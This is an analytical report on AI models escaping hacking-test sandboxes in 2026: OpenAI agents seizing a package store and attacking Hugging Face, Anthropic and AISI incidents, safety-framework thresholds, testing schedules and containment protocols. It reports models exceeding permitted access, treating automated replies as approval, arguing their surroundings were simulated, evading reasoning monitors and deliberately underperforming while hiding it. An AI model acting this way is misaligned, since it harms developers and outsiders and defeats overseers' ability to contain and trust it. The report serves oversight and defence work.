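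In 82% of runs on these scenarios, the model asked permission for a specific action, and each time the same automated reply told it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated that reply as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after stating that no human had written it. A person could have refused, but nobody is there to do so in long unattended runs, which also give a model the most time to find a way out.

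OpenAI, by contrast, reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both this and AISI's result could be right, because a model can behave better on average and worse in one unusual situation. AISI's situation is more relevant to the threat to a developer, because developers run hard hacking tests with the filters off on their newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

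### How much the setup changes behaviour

After the July compromise, OpenAI created an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can be more than a hundred times lower when the model runs with the instructions and supporting software of OpenAI's public products than with the lighter, generic prompts the company uses to evaluate research models.

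The result is preliminary, and "can fall" probably describes one of the better outcomes. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, and a drop from 50% to 0.5% would mean something quite different in practice from a drop from 1% to 0.01%. Still, the direction agrees with AISI's findings for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Opus 4.7.

GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in only one of 35 runs at AISI, where it had an open connection. At OpenAI, where the connection was closed, copies of the model joined the attack on Hugging Face. The OpenAI agents had a message board full of other agents' work, and many had very large reasoning budgets and tasks no model had solved. A developer that had seen only the AISI result might have considered the model fairly safe to test.

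### The dispute over causes

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By August 31, it was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, it added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. A company has an interest in blaming a misconfiguration instead of its model, so Anthropic's shift in the opposite direction makes the later account more credible.

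Operational failures partly explain the incidents. Anthropic still holds that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and the use of basic techniques against weak targets gives no reason to doubt this. AISI could also have prevented its incident by restricting internet access. But operational failures don't explain why models behaved differently in the same setup, or why OpenAI lost control even though it had closed the direct route.

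The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Epoch AI argued that the models' choice to hack Hugging Face was important, but that their ability to do it was no surprise. Several independent tests had already shown models finding unknown flaws and taking over realistic networks. Epoch AI was writing with hindsight, but the results it cited were available beforehand. The argument is persuasive for OpenAI's case, and it implies that the company could have known in June that its sandboxes faced an attacker this skilled. Epoch AI concedes that the exact details would have been hard to predict, and those details include the failure of the package store. The argument explains less about the Claude incidents, which took so little skill that a much weaker model could have caused them.

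Others start from the model's behaviour. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, groups these cases under the name "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way nobody wanted. Behaviour is the only factor present in every case, whether the barrier was closed, open by mistake or open by design. It is also the least stable factor, since a sentence in the prompt or a few more hours of failure can change it. OpenAI calls its incident misaligned behaviour in an outlier scenario, produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. "Outlier" seems too generous, because hard tasks and persistent agents are normal in hacking tests, and models at three organisations went out of bounds within a few months of one another.

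Whether an incident is attributed to skill, open access or model behaviour mostly affects what to fix first. But the three aren't equally good evidence that a model's hacking ability has overtaken its developer's security. An incident caused by an open connection would have happened whether or not the model could beat that security, so counting such incidents would exaggerate how many developers have been overtaken. They still matter because they show how a model may behave once it is skilled enough to break through security itself.

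### Whether good behaviour can replace containment

If models reliably stayed within their tasks, a developer could run one that was able to defeat the developer's security, at least when nobody was directing it to attack. This would be useful because containment costs money and slows research.

Even rare misbehaviour adds up over many runs. Suppose a model goes out of bounds in 20% of runs, close to the figure for Mythos 5 at AISI, and better instructions cut this a hundredfold to 0.2%. A developer that launches 10,000 runs should still expect about 20 attempts. If its barriers stop 99% of attempts, the expected number of successes falls to 0.2. The two reductions multiply, so dropping either measure would raise the expected number of successes a hundredfold, to 20.

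Once a model has passed the crossover, the arithmetic overstates how well barriers work, because agents can share what they find, as OpenAI's did. After the first success, a barrier that used to stop 99% of attempts may stop hardly any. Good behaviour matters most then, because it may be the only protection left, but shared messages can also lead agents to go out of bounds when they wouldn't have done so alone.

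A developer also has trouble verifying that a model behaves well. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. It has since added one, but expects that other gaps remain. A model may also recognise a simulated test, which can make it behave better or worse than it would on a real network. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real. Good behaviour in a simulation deserves less trust, because a model that recognises the test might act differently outside it.

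Misbehaviour can also weaken the monitoring meant to catch it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A developer that counts reasoning monitors as a separate layer of defence may therefore have fewer independent layers than it thinks.

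UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Anthropic agrees that isolation is necessary but adds that Claude should behave well when other safeguards fail. These positions are compatible, and both rightly require containment for a hacking test. The test is meant to find out what an unfamiliar model can do, so the developer has to build the containment before it has much evidence about how the model behaves.

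## Capability thresholds and the security they require

The largest AI developers have published rules for deciding how much protection a model needs. Under these *safety frameworks*, a company names a level of ability that would make a model dangerous (a *capability threshold*), tests new models for it, and commits to stronger protection for any model that reaches it. The rules let staff prepare in advance and let outsiders check whether a company kept its promises. But they protect a developer from its own model's hacking only if the model reaches the threshold before it can defeat the protections the company already has.

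### OpenAI's two cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It has two thresholds for hacking ability.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Builds zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal |
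| Security required | A published list of practices | Not specified in the 2025 text |
| Training and internal use | Security controls during development; safeguards against misaligned behaviour for large-scale internal use | Safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
| If protection isn't ready | No release | Halt further development |

The practices required at High include isolating workloads, giving each account only the access it needs, patching known flaws and keeping security staff on call around the clock. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, so these practices should have been in place when that model took part in the July attacks. The attacks exposed a shared login, excess permissions and an unpatched kernel flaw, which show that OpenAI hadn't fully applied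 these sensible practices to the clusters where it ran its hacking tests.

OpenAI begins a rating with automated tests, for which it has chosen warning scores in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the company's leadership, reads the results and can ask experts for a closer study. The group recommends a rating and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

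OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise. This makes some sense for a public release, because the world already faces the rival's model, but much less for the company's own network, because the rival's release doesn't make that network any harder to break into.

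The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and agents used only internally if they are a substantial advance in ability. It covers a model still in development only if the company's forecasts suggest it could pose a severe risk. A research prototype that a few staff use, like the one behind most of the July activity, could therefore go unassessed if nobody predicted how dangerous it would be.

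### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing if it couldn't protect a model well enough. The February 2026 revision dropped that unilateral commitment. Anthropic now relies more on regular risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. The revised policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and sabotage by the company's own models, but none specifically for hacking.

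In a risk report, a developer can assess a model's ability together with the sandboxes and monitoring around it, which is hard to do with a fixed threshold. But no action follows automatically if the argument that the risk is acceptable gets weaker. In August, Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings and conceded that its security wasn't built to stop the strongest attackers. Under the old policy, finding that security fell short of the required standard could have forced a pause.

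Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional harm. For such a model, the framework recommends security roughly at RAND's SL2, which should stop professional but opportunistic hackers. For a model that could automate AI research, it recommends SL4.

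SL2 is a defensible standard for keeping a thief from gaining one more hacking tool. But a model that adds a lot to high-impact attacks can probably get past defences meant to stop a $10,000 operation, so SL2 is hard to justify as protection against the model itself. The framework has a separate threshold for models whose reasoning and stealth might let them undermine human control. This threshold is closer to the crossover, although it is more about avoiding oversight than breaking into networks.

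DeepMind extends its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. But it describes its security levels as recommendations, and its willingness to follow them depends partly on whether other developers do the same.

### The evidence behind the Critical rating

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. The company confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

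The most direct evidence came from two long exercises on widely used software. People usually guide an AI agent through this kind of research by suggesting where to look and stopping it from following dead ends. In these exercises, OpenAI allowed its experts to supervise for safety but not to offer ideas. The model had the software's source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents.

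In the first exercise, the model broke out of a browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked the model to adapt its exploit to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In the second exercise, the model went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. This result matters more for a developer's own safety, because containers and virtual machines rely on operating systems to keep workloads apart.

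OpenAI also tested Astra on 20 serious browser flaws disclosed between June and August, to reduce the chance that the model had seen them in training. While working on these, Astra found and used two zero-days. Its perfect score on the older public version, ExploitBench, is weaker evidence of its hacking ability. In one task there, the model couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled.

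It is debatable whether this evidence meets the definition. One way a model can qualify is by building zero-day exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI's two exercises covered only one browser and one operating system. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The other way is to carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given a general goal, and the exercises fit this better. The Zero Energy runs described in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also fit it, but they took place three months after the rating.

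OpenAI's framework allows for this kind of doubt by treating test results as a lower bound and letting the company rate a model on all the evidence together. OpenAI was probably right not to wait for clearer proof, because rating a model too low can leave the company's own network exposed, which is worse than the delay caused by rating it too high.

On September 22, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol, a lower-cost alternative to Astra, only High. On November 17, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes as rating both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical. A developer can therefore expect to have several models at this level in use at once, and cheaper models usually run in larger numbers.

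### Whether OpenAI halted

For a Critical model, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development "until we have specified" adequate safeguards and security controls. The company stopped a good deal of work, partly because of the rating and partly because of the July incident.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some frontier training for two weeks |
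| August 7 | Began pausing Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls |
| August 18 | Still holding back its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run |
| September 1 | Confirmed the Critical rating |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra |

The halt was only partial, because smaller-scale training continued throughout. OpenAI could argue that the rule didn't require it to stop everything, since it had specified stricter controls by August 7 and allowed only work that met them. That reading is reasonable, but it lets a company satisfy the rule by writing its own standard after it already has the dangerous model.

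In the 2025 text of its framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on August 18 it was still working on the update. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dated back to 2023, when thresholds like Critical were still hypothetical.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger sandboxes for any workload that runs code written by a model, and network controls meant to prevent a single compromised workload or shared service from opening a way to the internet, as the package store did in July. OpenAI also encrypted saved copies of Astra, required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use, and limited who could use it at first. For the ExploitGym tests in the system card, OpenAI used a version of the tests that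 stays offline and doesn't install packages during a run.

The company also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, the alert at 12:03 on July 19 should have led to a pause by about 12:33. The agents didn't read OpenAI's stored secrets until more than two hours later, so a pause on schedule would have stopped them in time.

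That assumes the monitor recognises the activity as serious. When OpenAI merely told GPT-6 Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the monitor caught substantially fewer of its attacks on a decoy target. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught all of them. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades reasoning monitors better than its predecessor in some tests, and expects such monitoring to have little value soon. The results so far support only the narrower conclusion that a developer shouldn't rely on a monitor that reads only the reasoning.

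OpenAI also cited alignment as a reason for judging its safeguards sufficient. In tests modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into decoy infrastructure in 56% of runs on very hard tasks, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the tests resemble the incident OpenAI was trying to prevent from recurring. In AISI's simulations, which presented a different temptation, Astra attempted attacks on outside projects more often than Sol.

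OpenAI's leadership made the final decision that the safeguards were sufficient, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Only a summary of the report they relied on is public, because the full version contains details that could help attackers. The company believes that the safeguards on its products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, OpenAI was protecting outsiders from its models better than it protected its own research network.

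### Thresholds that point outward

Most cyber thresholds concern harm to the outside world, and most security requirements are about who might steal the model. Neither addresses whether the model could defeat the defences around it, so a company could follow its framework perfectly and still lose control of a cluster to a model that falls short of every threshold.

Events at OpenAI came close to this. Agents had full control of its package store by June 26, about six weeks before the company first suspected that any model was Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol, which joined the July attacks, was rated only High. On July 19, agents running on a model from Astra's family took over a research cluster, 18 days before staff concluded that Astra itself might be Critical. That model might have qualified as Critical if OpenAI had assessed it at the time, but the incident would still have revealed the danger before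 the rating did.

OpenAI's 2025 framework warns, under High, that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. Under Critical, it lists OpenAI's own infrastructure among the possible targets. But these warnings appear in the explanation of why the thresholds matter, and the thresholds themselves still refer to hardened targets in general. A model that can't beat a hardened target could still break out of the system holding it if that system is less secure.

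The general wording also makes the thresholds hard to apply. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman (2025) called the High threshold vague, thought Critical sounded extremely high, and pointed out that a model could greatly help human hackers long before it automated their work. A model reached Critical about 16 months after that critique, so the threshold was less remote than it sounded. The complaint about vagueness still applies, because "reasonably hardened" could describe very different networks, and what counts as hardened changes as attackers improve.

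A threshold tied to the developer's own defences would avoid some of this. The developer would give the model a copy of the system meant to contain it and record whether the model got out. The 2025 framework suggests a version of this called "canary evaluations", which test models against simpler, weaker copies of the developer's controls. A model that can't get past the weaker copy probably can't get past the real controls, and a model that does gives the developer a warning while the real controls still hold.

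OpenAI has since built a similar benchmark, Sandbox Bench, with 22 challenges involving software like that in the company's internal systems. All but one of the flaws are zero-days. GPT-6 Astra solved 10 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. Astra's successes included one of three programs that control outgoing network traffic.

The company says its security doesn't depend on this software alone, because containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines provide further layers. That is a fair point about any single flaw, but it is less reassuring about Astra, which also found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system. The benchmark tests each layer separately, so it doesn't measure how often the model would get through several in a row. OpenAI also hasn't tied any benchmark score to a specific level of protection.

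The system card treats the model's own unauthorised actions, including gaining access it shouldn't have and evading security controls, as a danger during internal development. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to go beyond the current framework and take more account of the environments in which models operate. Adding a threshold for escape from those environments to the framework would fix much of the problem.

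Any threshold also depends on tests that measure the model's full ability. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch such underperformance reliably. The model was following instructions, and there is no sign that it held back in the tests behind its Critical rating. The problem is more serious when a model scores just below a threshold, because the company would then be relaxing its protections based on a score that the model could have lowered.

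### What the law requires

Laws have begun to cover internal use, but they mostly require companies to have a plan and publish it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights from insiders and outsiders, and how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. These requirements address the point at which a model threatens its own developer more directly than most company thresholds do, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of security.

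SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers unauthorised access to model weights, or loss of control of a model, when this results in death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a model took over a research cluster without hurting anyone, the incident would be reportable only under the second provision, and a company could dispute whether that provision applied.

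The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. The code's measures against insiders also cover models that try to copy their own weights out of the developer's systems, so it explicitly treats the model as a possible attacker. But it focuses on protecting the weights, and a model can do serious damage to a research network without accessing them.

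In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. The document has separate risk tiers for "cyber offense" and "loss of control". The crossover involves both at once, so a company that assesses them separately could underestimate it. OpenAI still bases its decisions on its Preparedness Framework, so the gaps in that framework's thresholds matter for legal compliance too.

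New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

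Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further on enforcement. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors with access to research clusters could find the kind of gap that OpenAI missed in July, such as a shared login or an unpatched kernel. But if they only check whether a company has followed its own framework, they could approve a company whose models can already defeat its security.

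## When a model should be tested

A capability threshold protects a developer only if someone tests the model before it can do damage. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then the model may have been running inside the company for weeks or months.

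### Five moments to test

A developer can test a model, or at least estimate its ability, at five points. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model.

| Moment | What it can catch | What it comes too late for |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, by forecast | A planned model that current security probably couldn't hold | Nothing, but there is no model to test yet |
| At checkpoints during training | Fast-rising skill, or bad habits that training is rewarding | Harm earlier in the same run |
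| Before internal use | A trained model that could get past the company's controls | Harm during training |
| Before release | Danger to customers and the public | Harm during training and internal use |
| At intervals afterwards | Ability added by new tools, or security that has weakened | Harm since the previous test |

A forecast is the only one of these options that carries no risk, because no model is running yet. The developer estimates the range of hacking ability the planned model could have, then builds containment for the top of that range. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded AISI's trend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for a law requiring a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace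 the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the idea on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Testing a model during training lets its developer return to an earlier version if a problem appears. In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, restarted from a checkpoint saved before the model learned these habits, and changed the tasks. A developer could respond in the same way to a sudden rise in hacking skill, although the problem in this case was cheating. A developer that found such a problem only just before release would have far more training to undo.

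A test before internal use is the most relevant to the crossover, since it is the last chance to learn what a model can do before employees and other agents run it with real access. But internal use has no clear starting point, because a model in training already carries out tasks on the company's computers. OpenAI's agents, for example, could write to the shared package store during training runs.

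AISI suggested in October 2024 that events as well as dates should trigger later tests. Its examples included a model beating the previous best score on general benchmarks, a company adding tools such as web search, and outside researchers finding new ways to bring out a model's ability. These all concern the model, but a developer worried about its own network should also test again when the network's defences change. OpenAI's agents, for example, got through the rebuilt package store within two days of it coming online.

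### Why a test before release can be too late

METR made this argument in January 2025, when it was still mostly a prediction. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* warned that agents used inside a company might sabotage its research, copy out their own weights or recruit human supporters, and that some of this could happen during training. Testing before release does not catch this. METR compared AI developers with laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and with developers of nuclear technology, which must have strong security long before they deploy anything. The comparison is good, except that a laboratory usually knows which pathogen it is handling, while an AI developer often has to run its model to find out how dangerous it is.

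Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, put the point more strongly on X after the Hugging Face breach: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). On this view, a capable model with bad aims will already do harm during training or internal tests.

The July compromise supports this. The agents' message board in the package store grew out of training runs in May. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the hacking, so a test tied to release might never have happened. Apollo Research concludes that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the incident.

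However, an earlier hacking test may not have prevented the breach. The agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test of a model that was nowhere near release. Running the same test in the same environment a month earlier might only have made the breach happen sooner. In May, OpenAI needed people to read what agents were doing in training and report it to someone who could stop it. The incident therefore supports earlier containment and monitoring at least as strongly as it supports earlier testing.

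*We need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post by an Apollo Research employee, proposes something closer to this. Outsiders would test checkpoints, inspect the training tasks and records of what the model did, and review how the developer responded to warning signs. The post is about models that hide their goals, and doesn't discuss hacking skill. Even so, outsiders could have found the notes in the package store by inspecting the May training records, and could have learned by reviewing the response that one team knew things the incident leaders didn't.

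### Objections to testing earlier

An unfinished model may score well below the finished one because later training adds skill and testers may not yet know which tools and prompts suit the model. If a checkpoint breaks out of a copy of the company's sandbox, the finished model probably can too, but a checkpoint's failure is much weaker evidence that the finished model can't. An early test could do harm if staff treated such a failure as clearance for the rest of the training run.

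Early tests also cost money, probably more for good test material than for computation. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, twelve runs come to about $5,150, a tiny fraction of the cost of training. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, built on serious unpublished flaws. A single flaw of this kind, known as a zero-day, can sell for $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them could cost $1 million to $2 million. A developer whose own models find zero-days can avoid some of this expense.

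AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that stops a test once its estimate is precise enough. For a hacking test, this could reduce risk as well as cost, because each extra run gives the model another chance to escape the test environment.

Delay is a stronger objection to tests before release than to tests during training. No one can test the final model until it exists, so every day of testing can delay the release. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days where they used to get weeks. According to the Apollo post, checkpoint tests should avoid this delay because they can run alongside training, but that is true only if training continues without waiting for the result. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took almost two days. A model still in training would keep improving and carrying out more tasks in that time, so a developer that wants the test to protect it has to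 accept some delay.

Testing a model during training also raises a secrecy problem, because the testers see some of the company's most valuable information. The Apollo post distinguishes data that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from facts that fit in a few sentences, such as details of an algorithm. A company can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting outgoing traffic, but evaluators can remember short facts, so for those it has to rely on confidentiality agreements.

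This secrecy also leaves the public with less evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust. These concerns don't justify skipping early tests by a company's own staff, who already have access to the information.

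Testing during training has another weakness, which affects tests of behaviour more than tests of skill. Each time staff see something bad, they may change the training to remove it. The Apollo post points out that each change can be reasonable, yet together they can gradually select for a model that looks good to the people checking. Hacking tests are less vulnerable because a model can't fake a working exploit, though it could still deliberately underperform.

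### The test as an exposure

A developer has to build the environment for testing a model's hacking ability before it knows how strong that ability is. The environment must therefore be able to contain a model that hacks better than the developer expects. Otherwise, the test is safe only if the developer hasn't underestimated the model.

A developer can reduce the risk of testing by starting with a few short runs before doing many long ones. In the earlier example, the model had one chance in a thousand of getting past a control on each run. Ten independent runs carry about a 1% risk of at least one success, compared with 86% for 2,000 runs. The developer can read the first ten transcripts before deciding whether to continue. However, short runs may make the newest models look safer than they are, because these models gain most from long runs.

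After its own incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones. It concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now follows these steps and asks the same of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

1. Use a hardened sandbox, with no internet access by default, and check before every test that it is sealed.
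2. Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to escape under close human supervision.
3. Confirm that the task can be solved.
4. State which targets and actions are allowed.
5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it goes out of scope.

Of everything in this list, the escape trial comes closest to measuring the crossover directly, at least for one sandbox. Anthropic says it should take place without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The second sandbox raises the same problem, since nobody has yet tested it against this model. The model also has instructions to stop and report if it gets out, but these help only if it obeys them. Human supervision and the lack of internet access therefore matter a great deal.

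Anthropic also recommends running the trial at length, because a test may involve thousands of runs. If a model fails to escape in 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would produce around 30 escapes.

In the fourth step, Anthropic tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The second is a claim about the environment, and if it turns out to be false, the model has reason to doubt that anything around it is real. That is roughly what happened with Mythos 5.

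Live monitoring makes a test safer but less informative. Anthropic's new monitor blocks an attempt to escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The developer then knows that the model tried to escape, but not whether it would have succeeded, so a separate test of that is still needed. Anthropic had to modify the monitor for training, because a model rewarded during training could otherwise learn to evade it.

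OpenAI and AISI have also put containment first since their own incidents. On October 1, AISI published an update on security changes to its tests and the work that remained.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a box that will hold something much smarter than its builders. If he is right, a developer may eventually have a model that it can't safely test at full strength, and would have to judge it by testing weaker versions.

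### How long a result stays valid

Even a perfect test goes out of date as the developer trains better models. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, that length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over the *t* months between tests. The table uses AISI's two estimates of the doubling time, 8 months and 4.7 months.

| Time between tests | Growth at an 8-month doubling time | Growth at a 4.7-month doubling time |
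|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9% | 16% |
| 3 months | 30% | 56% |
| 6 months | 68% | 142% |

Suppose a developer believes that its defences will hold against any model that can complete tasks that would take a human expert up to ten hours, and it tests its best model every three months. On AISI's February 2026 estimate, the length of task a model can complete grows by a factor of 1.56 in three months, so today's result has to be below 10 ÷ 1.56, or about 6.4 hours, for the defences to last until the next test. On AISI's November 2025 estimate, which has slower growth, the result has to be below 7.7 hours. A model that scored seven hours would therefore be acceptable on the November estimate but not on the February one.

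This margin covers only steady growth. Suppose one model scores six hours, comfortably within the limit, and the next scores twelve. The company passes the crossover as soon as the new model is good enough, however soon the next scheduled test is. Hacking ability can rise this abruptly, as it did on Zero Energy between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The developer could demand a much larger margin, but then it would often hold back models that its defences could have contained. It would do better to test each new model before giving it wide access, and to schedule tests by date only for models that are already running.

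The test may also be wrong by more than the margin. Raising the token limit lengthened AISI's estimate of the best models' time horizon about sevenfold, an increase that would take around 13 months at a 4.7-month doubling time. A developer that tests with too small a token budget could therefore underestimate its model by more than a year's progress, even if it tests strictly every three months. The ten-hour limit in the example is also invented, and a real developer would have trouble working out its own because nobody rates the difficulty of attacking a network in hours.

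### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that the purpose is to slow the process in which AI models improve their successors, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

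Amodei himself proposes legislation with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate, calculating that it would add up to only 84 days over six generations of models. Lifland is more positive. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout a period of very fast progress, this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

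Both critics judge the wait by how much it slows AI progress, but how well it protects against the crossover depends on what Anthropic does in the two weeks. Fourteen days is enough time for a serious set of hacking tests before the model starts working on its successors. It is also slightly longer than the 9 to 11 days that OpenAI took to discover each of the main compromises in July, so if a similar problem occurred in the first days of testing, Anthropic might discover it before the wait ended.

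But under the announced rule, the end of the wait doesn't depend on any test result. The rule restricts only one use of the model, and it starts only after training ends. OpenAI's agents did their damage during training runs and hacking tests, so a rule like this wouldn't have stopped them.

Other checks have focused on internal use. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR could read the raw reasoning of four companies' internal models, but it wasn't deciding whether the companies could start using them. OpenAI made alignment tests a condition of using Astra internally, but those tests measured how the model behaved, and a well-behaved model can still be past the crossover.

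### Outside assessors inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside assessors work inside the companies, where they can study models long before release. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that such assessors can observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to employees. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what assessors should see or how they should report it.

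In October, Anthropic went further by giving METR more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this access as employee-like and says METR will publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Using company equipment should avoid some of the weakness that reportedly let a group access Mythos Preview with a contractor's login in April, but the arrangement still gives more people inside access.

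OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with four organisations and narrower terms.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against the company, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a planned test of its monitors |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture problems such as deception |
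| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

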